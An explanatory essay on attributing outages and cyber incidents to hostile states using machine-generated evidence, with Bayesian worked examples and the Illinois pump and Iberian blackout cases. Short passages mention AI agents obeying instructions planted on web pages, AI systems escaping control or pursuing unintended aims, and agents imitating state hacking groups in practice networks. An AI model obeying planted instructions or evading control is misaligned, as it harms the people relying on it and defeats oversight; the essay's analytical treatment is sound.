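# Attributing unexplained harms to hostile states when the evidence is machine-generated

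## What it means to attribute an unexplained harm

To attribute a harm is to judge what caused it and, if it was deliberate, who carried it out and who is responsible. Governments attribute breaches of computer networks, power grid failures and damage to undersea cables, and they would have to do the same if they suspected a rival of tampering with the weather. Without an attribution, a victim cannot punish anyone for the harm and may struggle to stop it, while a wrong attribution may lead it to punish a country that did nothing. Much of the evidence has long consisted of machine-generated logs and sensor readings. AI systems now add to it, because attackers use them to break into networks and analysts use them to identify the attackers.

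Attributing an unexplained harm means answering several questions. Clark and Landau, writing about the internet, described the "attribution problem" as more than one problem: who owns the machine, where it is, and which person is responsible for what it did. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes the machine, the person who started it and the party ultimately responsible, but first asks whether the system misbehaved at all and whether foul play was the cause. For harms beyond computing, the questions are, in order, whether anything abnormal happened, whether it was deliberate, which machine or material did it, who operated it, and which state, if any, directed or tolerated it.

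### An invented outage

Suppose that at 2:14 one winter morning the circuit breakers at a substation open and 200,000 homes lose power. Breakers are supposed to open when a line carries a dangerous current, so the outage alone doesn't show that anything abnormal happened. Lin similarly points out that a computer program that turns bad input into a bad result has worked correctly. In this case, measurements show normal current on every line, and an engineer confirms that the protection settings were right. This evidence shows that something abnormal happened, about as firmly as such things can be established, but the cause could still be a worn part, a software fault or an enemy attack.

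The control-room log contains "open" commands sent under the account of an engineer who was asleep at home. A forgotten maintenance script could have sent them, but on her workstation investigators find a hidden program that waited for a set time, issued the commands and then tried to erase itself. They now treat the outage as deliberate, even without a suspect. Lin observes that some behaviour is so likely to be malicious that investigators presume bad intent before they know who was responsible.

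The program came from a rented server in country A. The hosting company's connection records match the utility's, so there is no longer any doubt about which machine was used. But anyone with a payment card could have rented it from anywhere. Police in A seize the server and identify the man who controlled it, a freelance hacker living in country B. He has worked for criminals and, once, for B's military intelligence service. Nothing on the server shows whether B ordered the attack, paid for it, knew about it and did nothing, or learned of it only afterward.

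Even "B was behind it" could mean several things. Lin borrows a scale from the security scholar Jason Healey that runs from a state that forbids hacking but can't stop it, through states that tolerate, encourage or direct it, to one that conducts it with its own forces. He argues that where responsibility begins on this scale is a question of law and politics, which no amount of technical evidence can settle.

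Uncertainty compounds along the chain. If the investigators are 90% sure of each of the five answers, assuming the earlier ones are right, they are only 59% sure of all five (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). But the evidence doesn't have to arrive in order. An intercepted instruction from one of B's ministers could establish that B directed the attack even if the hacker is never identified. Not everyone needs all five answers, either. The utility needs to know which machine to cut off, a prosecutor needs to know who the hacker is, and only a government considering retaliation needs to know whether B directed the attack.

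AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, complicate the questions of who the operator was and what they intended. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm that an agent's operator wanted from harm that the operator did not. In the unintended case, the operator may have set too broad a goal or configured the tools badly, or the agent may have obeyed instructions that a stranger planted on a web page. So the hidden program on the engineer's workstation would be weaker evidence of a human plan if an agent could have written it while pursuing some other task. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped control, describes a shift from asking "who?" to asking "what?", because an odd pattern of activity may reflect misalignment (a system pursuing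 aims its makers did not intend), a human who has hijacked the system, or normal operation under unusual conditions.

When an AI system initiates an operation, attribution still involves questions about people, but they concern an earlier moment. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) asks whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and holds that a finding on one of these does not entail a finding on another. It also notes that a commander approves the system before the attack, and can therefore disclaim knowledge of what the system went on to do.

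### Evidence that machines produce

Machine-generated evidence is any evidence that a machine produced, from a circuit breaker's timestamp to a language model's attribution of a piece of code to an author. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts rules for the US federal courts, had proposed a reliability test for "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. Most commenters found the term too broad, and the committee's redraft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead. The rule may never take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For attribution, it is useful to distinguish records that machines keep automatically, traces and forgeries that an attacker's AI produces, and conclusions that an analyst's AI generates, because they can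 mislead in different ways.

Automatic records such as log entries and sensor readings seem neutral because nobody decides to write them. The usual mistake is to read too much into them. The log in the invented outage recorded which account was used, but the account's owner was in bed at the time. Internet addresses can be just as hard to tie to a person. Lin notes that some providers share one address among many subscribers and may keep the record of who was using it only briefly. Clocks also drift, sensors lose their calibration, and an intruder with enough access can edit or delete a log. If a system never recorded remote logins, its logs can't show whether someone broke in that way.

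An AI system that carries out an intrusion determines much of what investigators later find, such as the code, the commands and the order of the steps. Analysts recognise hacking groups largely by their habitual methods, known as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which an AI system can copy. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on one language model the published profiles of five state-linked groups and ran them on practice networks. All ten runs on a simulated company network ended in a compromise, and 55–80% of the techniques the agents used in those runs matched the profile of the group they were imitating. This overlap with a public catalogue makes a match with a group's known habits weaker evidence than it was, but it does not show that an experienced analyst with other sources would have named the wrong group.

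An attacker could even use AI to fabricate a recording in which one of country B's officers orders the outage. Because such forgeries are possible, B could also dismiss a genuine recording as fake if it were guilty. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules mentions this effect, commonly called the "liar's dividend".

**Conclusions drawn by an analyst's AI.** One well-supported attribution takes weeks of an analyst's time, according to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cybersecurity. It proposes that agents collect and compare the evidence, suggest culprits with reasons, and flag weak or contradictory evidence. This could save time, but the system may have learned from cases unlike the one at hand, its makers may have built errors into it, and often nobody can explain how it reached its answer. Balassone and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models gave inconsistent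 and overconfident attributions, particularly where labelled examples were scarce. Once someone pastes a model's answer into a report, the next reader may also assume that a person checked it.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules distinguishes between authenticity and reliability, a distinction that also applies outside courtrooms. A forged recording is inauthentic because it is not what its presenter claims. A model's verdict can be authentic, in that the named system really produced it, and still be wrong. Checking that nobody tampered with the output does not correct that error. The committee's draft suggests that judges warn jurors against assuming that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it.

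### How sure, and on what basis

Likelihood is how probable someone judges a conclusion to be, as in "There is a 75% chance that country B directed the outage." To reach a sound figure, an analyst starts with the base rate, which is how often outages have such a cause, and updates it on the evidence using a formula called Bayes' rule.

Analytic confidence describes how good and complete the basis for a judgement is. Suppose two analysts both estimate a 75% chance that B was involved. One has the seized server, intercepted messages and a source in B's defence ministry, which conflict on a few points. The other has only the hacker's employment history and an anonymous tip. The second analyst should have low confidence in the estimate, and one new fact could change it drastically.

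US intelligence analysts must explain both how likely a judgment is to be true and how confident they are in it. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, also forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. A minister who reads "we have high confidence that B probably did it" may well remember only "high confidence" and "B did it".

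Calibration is how closely an analyst's stated probabilities match how often the analyst is right. An analyst who gives 80% to a hundred attributions is well calibrated at that level if eighty prove correct, and overconfident if only sixty do. A perfectly calibrated analyst can still be no help: if five suspects are guilty equally often, always giving each of them 20% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the culprit. Calibration is also hard to measure in attribution, because in many cases the truth never comes out.

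A false flag is evidence that someone plants to shift blame to another party. The attacker in the invented outage might write the hidden program's comments in the language of country C and work only during C's office hours. This may still serve the attacker's purpose even if the intelligence services of C's accusers detect the deception. The Cipher Brief, a US national-security news outlet, notes that a false flag may aim to undermine the public's confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond.

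### Who makes attributions

Intelligence agencies can follow the chain furthest. They intercept messages, recruit human sources and, as Lin describes, sometimes place monitoring software in an adversary's networks before any attack takes place. They therefore have a chance of learning who gave an order, which can almost never be learned from a victim's own logs. They are reluctant to publish their evidence because this can expose how they got it, so outsiders must often take their conclusions on trust. They also work for governments that have policies towards the suspects. Lin remarks that national-security officials, unlike a judge or jury, are predisposed to decisions they believe advance the national interest. Under ODNI's standards, analysts must keep their judgements free of that influence, but outsiders have little means of checking whether they did.

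National cyber agencies, which help utilities, hospitals and ministries defend themselves, see what victims report and what partner governments share. Their daily work is repairing damage, for which the method of attack matters more than the attacker's nationality. Police can compel companies to hand over subscriber records and can seize servers in countries willing to help. When one government publicly accuses another, the statement is partly a diplomatic act. The Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung compared such statements in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* and found that only some mention evidence and few give any level of confidence or likelihood.

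Private security firms see the networks of their customers, which may include many victims of the same group. Lin considers it an advantage that they can publish what they find, because independent analysts get material to examine and officials can discuss a case without revealing secrets. He is less comfortable with the firms' motives. A report that names a foreign army unit is good advertising, and the race to publish before competitors may lower its quality. Officials may also have quietly suggested where to look, making a report less independent of the government's view than it seems. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a conference paper from inside the industry (an APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a well-resourced hacking group), adds that firms sell such reports in six-figure subscriptions, that customers press for someone to blame, and that how a team characterises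 attackers varies with its visibility, position and incentives. Some firms try to make attribution more rigorous. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes a scoring system meant to tie the stated confidence to evidence rather than to an individual analyst's opinion, though this is the company's account of its own method.

Scientists and engineers matter most where the harm is physical. They can often use measurements, satellite data and simulations to tell whether a failure or strange weather falls outside the normal range, or what a sample of particles contains, but their instruments do not detect intent. They normally publish their methods, so rivals can find mistakes. But they too have a stake in the answer, because a striking result brings attention and funding, and an expert who has publicly backed one explanation may be slow to drop it.

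AI companies are the newest source of attributions. A company that hosts a language model can keep records of each request and the account that sent it, which may lead to an operator whom no victim could find. But as Chocron and colleagues explain, the company sees only the traffic to and from its model, not what the agent then does in the outside world. The victim sees the harmful acts but cannot tell which company's model or whose account is behind them, so neither can connect the acts to an account on its own. The company also has mixed incentives. Exposing a foreign spy ring makes it look vigilant and perhaps makes its product look formidable, while a finding that its own system caused the harm by accident could drive away customers or bring a lawsuit. An attacker who runs a model entirely on his own hardware leaves no such records with any company.

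## How evidence should change the estimate of who did it

When the hypothetical outage begins, the investigators don't yet know about the engineer's account or the hidden program. They can still estimate the probability of an attack if they know how often unexplained outages turn out to be attacks. Suppose 2 in 100 are. Bayes' rule then determines how much each new piece of evidence should raise or lower that estimate. The rates in this example are round numbers, not measurements.

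### From base rate to estimate

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A base rate of 2 in 100 means odds of 2 to 98. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. If the utility's AI detector flags 90% of attacks but also 5% of accidents, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. A flag therefore raises the odds of an attack from 2:98 to 36:98, which is a probability of about 27%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 unexplained outages, 20 are attacks, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 accidents, so only 18 of the 67 flagged outages are attacks.

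Many people would guess closer to 90% because they forget how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this to software that watches computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected that nobody would bother to respond to them.

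A detector's error rate is also an average over different kinds of case. Suppose five in six accidental outages are storm damage, of which the detector flags 1%, and the rest are software faults, of which it flags 25%. The average is 5%. On a calm night, however, software faults are the only innocent explanation, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6, not 18. The base rate also changes, to 2 attacks for every 16 or so accidents. The two corrections nearly cancel here, giving about a 31% probability of attack, but an analyst who made only one of them would be badly wrong.

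Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order in which evidence arrives shouldn't change the estimate, but with language models it often does. In the mock trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the models' conviction probabilities depended on whether the strong evidence came early, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also found that language models generally violate the rule when updating on evidence in a prompt. It is safer to ask a model how probable each piece of evidence is under each explanation, check those figures, and do the multiplication separately.

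### Two reports from one log

Suppose a second AI system examines the outage and also reports an attack. If it were as accurate as the detector and its errors were independent of the detector's, the odds would rise by another factor of 18, to 648 to 98, a probability of about 87%.

But suppose both systems read the same control-room logs. An odd entry that misled one will probably mislead the other. The likelihood ratio for the second report should therefore be calculated only from outages that the first system has already flagged. If the second system agrees with 95% of the correct flags and 80% of the false ones, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, and the probability rises from 27% to 30%. An analyst who counts the same log twice would mislead officials by reporting 87%.

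In a simple case, where k measurements have normally distributed errors of the same size and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the measurements are worth k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten measurements are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more can never raise the total above 1.25. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the equivalent for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.7 when the correlation was 0.3, and one when they were exact copies.

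Some language models treat copies of a report as confirmation of it. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models false claims about invented people, backed by either one news report or three identical reprints. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three. A note saying that all three came from a single wire story barely lowered phi4's acceptance rate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when given the same note.

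Shao and colleagues found that the obvious remedy, telling a model to count each source once, can make its estimates less accurate. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, but when the reports from each source had independent errors, their answers moved further from the correct probability because they had discarded real evidence. For example, two engineers who separately inspect the same breaker share a source, but the second may notice something the first missed.

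An analyst needs to know where each report came from to decide how much to discount it, and the text may not reveal this. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that identical sets of reports can justify different conclusions depending on their hidden origins. Bara also had AI agents write up to 32 reports from one piece of evidence and combined them as if they were independent. The resulting ranges contained the true value 94% of the time with one report and 26% with 32. A program that tried to remove duplicates by similarity responded to how the reports were worded and hardly at all to whether they shared a source. So an agency that uses several AI analysts needs a record of which logs, tools and earlier reports each one used.

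Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong.

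### What forgery does to a clue

Suppose the investigators have now found the hidden program and are sure the outage was an attack. Group A carries out one in five attacks of this kind, so the odds that A did it start at 1 to 4. The program scrambles its code in an unusual way that appears in 80% of A's attacks and 5% of everyone else's. The likelihood ratio is therefore 16, which raises the odds to 4 to 1 and the probability that A is responsible from 20% to 80%.

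That calculation assumes nobody is imitating A. If other groups deliberately copy the signature in 30% of their attacks, and it turns up by coincidence in 5% of the remaining 70%, it appears in 33.5% of their attacks. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.80 / 0.335, or about 2.4, and the probability that A did it is only 37%. The ratio falls because investigators would now see the signature more often if A were innocent, even though A uses it as often as before.

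| How often others copy the signature | Likelihood ratio | Probability that A did it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 | 80% |
| 1% of attacks | 13 | 77% |
| 10% | 5.5 | 58% |
| 30% | 2.4 | 37% |
| 79% | 1.0 | 20% |

At 79% the signature is worthless. Above that it points slightly away from A, because the forgers include it more reliably than A does.

It is hard to measure how often attackers copy each other, but *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues, 2016) provides a figure from a hacking contest. At the 2013 DEFCON conference in Las Vegas, 20 teams attacked each other's servers while the organisers recorded who sent what. Just under 35% of the distinct attacks came from more than one team against the same target. A team could capture a rival's working attack and reuse it within minutes, so most teams were probably trying to score points rather than frame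 anyone. Spies have different incentives, so 35% isn't an estimate for them. Still, it shows that an attack's signature can lose much of its value as evidence of who did it, even when no one intends a false flag.

Evidence that is hard to fake remains informative because few attackers will fake it. Anyone can add comments in a foreign language, but building an attack on a rival's unpublished source code requires stealing the code first. If only 1% of other attackers can or will do that, the likelihood ratio stays near 13. *An Argumentation-Based Reasoner to Assist Digital Investigation and Attribution of Cyber-Attacks* (Karafili, Wang and Lupu, 2019) describes a tool, ABR, that has a similar rule. ABR treats similar malware as a sign of the same attacker only if neither program has been on sale on the black market. The analyst has to supply that information because ABR can't find it.

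The weight of a piece of evidence should depend on how hard it would be for the plausible forgers to fake. A theft that is beyond a criminal gang may be routine for an intelligence service. Forgery can also get easier over time. When a security firm publishes a group's signature, defenders can search for it, but anyone who wants to imitate the group can copy it. Balassone and colleagues gave AI agents public profiles of hacking groups, and the results suggest that habits of attack are now fairly easy to copy.

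### Culprits who aren't on the list

Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the explanations considered, so a system limited to a fixed list of suspects can become nearly certain of one just because the others fit the evidence even worse. Suppose suspects A, B and C were equally likely beforehand, and the evidence would appear in 1% of A's attacks and 0.1% of attacks by B or C. The probability that A did it is then 83%, even though A's attacks rarely leave such evidence. If we add an unknown actor who was equally likely beforehand and would leave such evidence 5% of the time, the probability for A drops to 16%.

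The possible answers also have to include "no actor". After the detector's flag in the example, there is still a 73% chance that the outage was an accident. A system that has to choose between A, B and C can't give that answer, even though it is the most probable one.

The system in Weinberg's *ARCANE* (2026) uses a closed list. It compares the traces of a new intrusion with those of earlier ones and uses Bayes' rule to choose among eight simulated state-linked groups. It starts by giving each group a probability of 12.5%, leaving nothing for an unknown group. On invented data, it picked the right group 30.7% of the time, with an average confidence of 13.7%. Its confidence stayed close to the starting figure because the groups' traces were so alike. Every test case came from one of the eight groups, so the experiment didn't test an attack by a ninth, which the system would have had to attribute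 to one of the eight.

In the DEFCON data, many attributions were wrong because the true attacker had been left off the list of suspects. Nunes and colleagues first used rules to narrow 19 possible attackers to a handful, then had a machine-learning classifier choose among those left. With their simplest rules, the true attacker was on the short list in only 66% of cases, so the classifier could not be right in the other 34%. A later version kept an average of about 2.5 more suspects per case than the version before it. The true attacker was then on the list in 78% of cases instead of 68%, and accuracy rose from 53% to 62%.

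Any likelihood for an unknown attacker will be rough, because it is hard to say how one would behave. Past cases can help if analysts count how often an intrusion turned out to be the work of a group nobody had considered. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) gives a procedure for a specific explanation that investigators overlooked. They add it to the explanations on its side of the question, rescale their weights to sum to one, and recalculate. This works only if the new explanation gets a probability above zero, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Some firms allow for an unknown attacker in practice. TrendAI, for example, describes a temporary stage in which its analysts group related intrusions before they settle on a name for the attacker.

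### When nothing turns up

Failing to find something can also be evidence, and the same rule applies. The detector raises no alarm for 10% of attacks and 95% of accidents, so the likelihood ratio when it raises no alarm is 0.10 / 0.95. The probability of an attack then falls from 2% to about 0.2%.

That assumes the detector was working. If it was down for maintenance, it would have been silent whether or not there was an attack, so the estimate should stay at 2%. If investigators learn that it failed a minute before the outage, the failure could be evidence of an attack, because intruders have a reason to disable detectors.

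Suppose that, later in the case, an opponent's intelligence agency thinks there is a 50% chance that country B's government ordered the attack. It then searches its intercepted messages and finds no order. If it normally intercepts 60% of such orders, the probability falls to 29%. If it intercepts only 5%, the probability falls only to 49%. "We found no evidence that B ordered it" is therefore hard to interpret unless the agency also discloses how likely it was to find an order if one existed.

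Some automated systems skip this step. *Argumentation-based Security for Social Good* (2017) sets out simple attribution rules, including a default that a country did not carry out an attack if there is no evidence against it. That presumption is sensible for deciding whom to accuse, but it is wrong as a judgement of probability, because a competent attacker may leave no evidence. The absence of an alarm can mislead in a related way. In Axelsson's example, a record without an alarm is almost certainly harmless, but this is because intrusions are so rare, and it would be nearly as certain if the detector were broken.

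### Ambiguous evidence and formal alternatives

So far each piece of evidence has come with exact percentages, but often nobody knows them. The economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this problem in 1961 with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to draw to win. Giving each colour a 50% probability in both urns leaves out the difference these people care about, which is that they know the mixture only in the first.

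AMBARGO, a method for attribution from ambiguous evidence, uses the Choquet integral, a kind of average in which the weights of the separate possibilities don't have to add up to 1. Suppose "attack" has a weight of 0.2, "accident" has a weight of 0.5, and the remaining 0.3 could belong to either. Sending a forensic team would save the utility $10 million if this was an attack and $2 million if it was an accident. The Choquet integral starts with the $2 million that the utility saves in either case, then adds the extra $8 million multiplied by the weight for "attack", for a total of $3.6 million. If the 0.3 had all gone to "attack", the total would have been $6 million. The method assigns the ambiguous 0.3 to the possibility in which the team saves less. This is cautious, and the weights still show how much is unknown, but there are several competing rules for updating them when new evidence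 arrives, and these can give different results.

Argumentation-based reasoners either use rules without probabilities or combine the two. They build arguments for and against each suspect and use priorities to decide which argument prevails. ABR, for example, treats a country as a possible culprit if it had a motive and the capability. Its rule clearing anyone without the capability overrides a public claim of responsibility. If a needed fact is missing, ABR can assume it provisionally and flag it for the analyst to check. It also prints the rules behind each answer, so an analyst can see which step to dispute. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (Shakarian, Simari and colleagues, 2014) proposes InCA, which combines such arguments with probabilities for cases where the evidence is both uncertain and contradictory.

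Karafili and colleagues tried ABR on several famous attacks. For Stuxnet, the malicious program discovered in 2010 at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, it returned the United States and Israel. For the 2014 theft of data from Sony Pictures, which US agencies blamed on North Korea, it returned North Korea, Iran and the group that had claimed credit. For the Conficker worm it returned no suspects, but it did return a suggestion to look for people with interests in Ukraine, because the first version avoided machines with Ukrainian keyboards. These results mostly match published opinion, but that is a weak test because the researchers had written about 200 rules from public reports on attacks and had not checked that the rules were correct. ABR also lists every suspect it can connect to a motive and sufficient resources, without indicating how probable each one is.

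The DEFCON contest allowed a better test because the organisers knew who had launched each attack. A classifier alone identified the right team 37% of the time, and adding Nunes and colleagues' best set of rules raised that to 62%. Some of the gain came from rules about how quickly particular teams reused attacks. The researchers could learn these rules from thousands of examples collected over a single weekend, but investigators of state attacks rarely have comparable data.

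### Whose base rate?

Critics find the base rate the easiest part of Bayes' rule to attack. Axelsson admitted that his own base rates were subjective, even though he was only estimating how often a computer network suffers an intrusion. If country B has never caused a blackout in a neighbouring country, there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. An analyst who puts the chance that it would do so at 10% is making a political judgement about B's government, and the calculation that follows may make that judgement look scientific.

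ABR has no base rates, but it still relies on political judgements. It named Iran in the Sony case because its background knowledge included poor relations between Iran and the United States. Under another of its rules, a country on good terms with the victim has no motive, which makes friendly countries harder to suspect even though they sometimes spy on each other. Giving every group an equal probability also involves a political assumption, because each country's share depends on how many of its groups are listed. Three of the eight groups in Weinberg's simulation are North Korean and one is Iranian, so before any evidence arrives North Korea has a 37.5% chance of being responsible and Iran 12.5%. Splitting the Iranian group into two entries would nearly double Iran's share.

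Analysts can at least state the base rate separately and show how much the conclusion depends on it. With the detector's likelihood ratio of 18, someone who starts at 1% should end at 15%, and someone who starts at 10% should end at 67%. They disagree only about how often such attacks happen, so arguing about the detector won't resolve their disagreement. Stronger evidence would bring them closer, to 91% and 99% with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Analysts should also state the likelihood ratios separately and show how much the conclusion depends on them, because a guess that rivals copy A's signature 30% of the time is no more certain than a guess about B's intentions. An official who wants a particular answer can still choose numbers that produce it, but colleagues who see those numbers can try others.

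## Telling an attack from an accident

Investigators can judge how probable a piece of evidence would be in an accident only if they know how such accidents unfold. Engineers learn this about machines and power grids by investigating failures, and they work in much the same way whether or not they suspect an enemy. They put the records in order, reconstruct what happened, test whether ordinary faults could have caused it, and look for the traces that an attack would have to leave.

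### How engineers investigate a failure

Records are hard to put in order because differences between clocks can make events appear out of sequence. In the invented outage, suppose the control-room log shows an "open" command at 2:14:09.0 and, at 2:14:09.6, the breaker's reply that it had opened. A recorder at the substation, which sets its clock by satellite, shows the breaker opening at 2:14:07.1. Without correction, these times put the opening almost two seconds before the command, which would rule out the command as the cause of the outage. But both devices recorded the same opening, so their clocks can be compared. If the reply takes a tenth of a second to arrive, the control-room clock must be 2.4 seconds fast. The command therefore went out at 2:14:06.6, half a second before the breaker opened.

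Once the clocks agree, engineers can build a timeline in which each step should follow from the one before. When a line disconnects, for example, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. Engineers can test the sequence by simulating the grid from its measured state just before the failure. If the simulated grid collapses as the real one did, the known faults were enough to cause the outage. If the simulated grid stays up, the account is missing something, perhaps an attack or a protective device set wrongly years ago.

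Even a simulation that matches can't rule out an attack, because an intruder could have changed that device's setting the night before and produced the same currents and voltages. So investigators also work out what an attacker would have had to do and which records that would have affected. Traces that the attack would have had to leave are more useful than those that merely look suspicious, such as a login from abroad, which has many innocent explanations. If the suspected attack required a remote command to open the breaker, and a complete log from a device the intruder couldn't reach contains no such command, investigators can rule out that attack.

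### Why suspicion comes first

Telling an attack from an accident takes weeks at best, and often most of a year. One odd fact is enough to raise suspicion, and anyone who searches old records after a failure is likely to find one. Suppose a plant has 50 remote logins a day and one in 1,000 looks strange for an innocent reason. An investigator who reads five months of logs can expect to find seven or eight strange logins, whatever caused the failure.

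People also interpret odd facts in light of what they already fear. When a US water pump failed in November 2011, security specialists had spent a year worrying about the Stuxnet attack on Iran. *Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs*, in The Christian Science Monitor, describes a sharp rise in sensitivity to attacks on industrial controls. In the Baltic, cables began breaking while Russia was at war with Ukraine and European governments were accusing it of arson and of putting incendiary devices on cargo planes. On the first day, reporters ask ministers who did it, when engineers may not yet have reached the site.

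### The Illinois water pump

On November 10, 2011, an intelligence-sharing centre run by the state of Illinois circulated a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It alleged that someone using an internet address in Russia had broken into a water utility's control system and switched it on and off until a pump burned out. The report leaked, and by November 18 Krebs on Security (2011) had described the incident as apparently part of a larger intrusion at a US software provider.

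ICS-CERT, the federal team that handles attacks on industrial control systems, learned of the claim on November 16. According to its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), the team first examined a log file and found no support in it for the claim. It then sent people to the utility to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more logs. On November 23, thirteen days after the original report, ICS-CERT announced that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion or of stolen passwords, and no "malicious or unauthorized traffic from Russia".

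The Russian address was real, however. Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the control system, had logged in while on holiday in Russia in June. The pump failed five months later, and that gap should have weakened the connection. "I could have straightened it up with just one phone call," Mimlitz told Wired, according to Datamation's *Illinois Water Pump Problems Weren't Caused by Russian Hackers* (2011). The login carried his name as well as the address, so the people who wrote the report could have called him.

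Joe Weiss, the control-systems specialist who had publicised the claim, was not satisfied by the denial. He wanted to know how the Illinois centre could have given so much detail about things that were simply true or false, such as whether there was a Russian address (SiliconANGLE, 2011). His question was fair, because ICS-CERT had not explained the address. It had denied only "malicious or unauthorized" traffic, which did not rule out an authorised login from Russia, but without an explanation readers could easily conclude that one side had made something up.

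ICS-CERT also hadn't found out why the pump failed, and its analysis was continuing when it published. Pumps wear out, so an unexplained pump failure is unremarkable. Investigators don't always need the true cause to reject the claim of an attack. They had the logs, the equipment and the people who used it, and those sources should have shown some trace of an intrusion of the kind alleged.

According to RFE/RL, the Illinois centre and the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office kept spreading the report after the FBI had established that it was baseless. Department officials later told a Senate inquiry that the report had done "exactly what it's supposed to do – generate interest", according to a Wired article reproduced in Infowarrior's *DHS Issued False 'Water Pump Hack' Report; Called It a 'Success'*. Officials who judge a warning by the interest it generates have little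 reason to phone and check it before they issue it.

### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, at 12:32, generators in Spain began to disconnect from the grid. About 90 seconds later mainland Spain and Portugal had no power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and took 16 hours to restore it, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours.

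People immediately suspected a cyberattack, mainly because the failure was so large and fast, although nobody had produced a trace of an intruder. Spain's grid operator soon ruled out a cyberattack, but on April 29 a judge at the national criminal court opened an inquiry into whether one had occurred. Spanish law could treat such an attack as terrorism. Media reports also blamed an unusual atmospheric phenomenon, an explanation the Spanish and Portuguese authorities rejected.

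ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel to investigate the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The panel gathered data from generators, large electricity users and grid operators, and kept the question of what happened separate from why it happened. ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) announced a factual report on October 3, with a detailed sequence of events, and left the root causes to a final report, which appeared on March 20, 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout.

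The panel found that voltage had risen out of control. Voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. A generator that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. If it disconnects, the voltage rises, and other generators may then disconnect automatically to avoid damage. Some of those were also absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further. Dozens of power stations can shut down this way within seconds without anyone coordinating them, so the speed of the collapse was poor evidence of an attack.

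The 2025 Iberian blackout had no single cause. ENTSO-E (2026) lists oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differences in how operators regulated voltage, rapid cuts in output, generator disconnections and uneven means of stabilising the grid. The experts called it a "perfect storm", according to The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026). Engineers design large grids to survive one fault, and they normally do, so the failures that bring one down tend to involve several. Even so, an explanation with many causes is harder to believe than a single culprit, and it can feel like an excuse.

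The engineering account shows that the collapse could have happened without a cyberattack, but it can't rule out that someone had tampered with a voltage setting beforehand. To check for tampering, a committee appointed by the Spanish government examined the computers. On June 17, 2025, seven weeks after the blackout, the government reported that the committee had found no evidence of a cyberattack on the grid operator, the control centres or the power plants. The committee did find security weaknesses and recommended fixing them. Its negative finding is strong for the systems it examined, and the engineering account strengthens it by leaving no part of the collapse unexplained.

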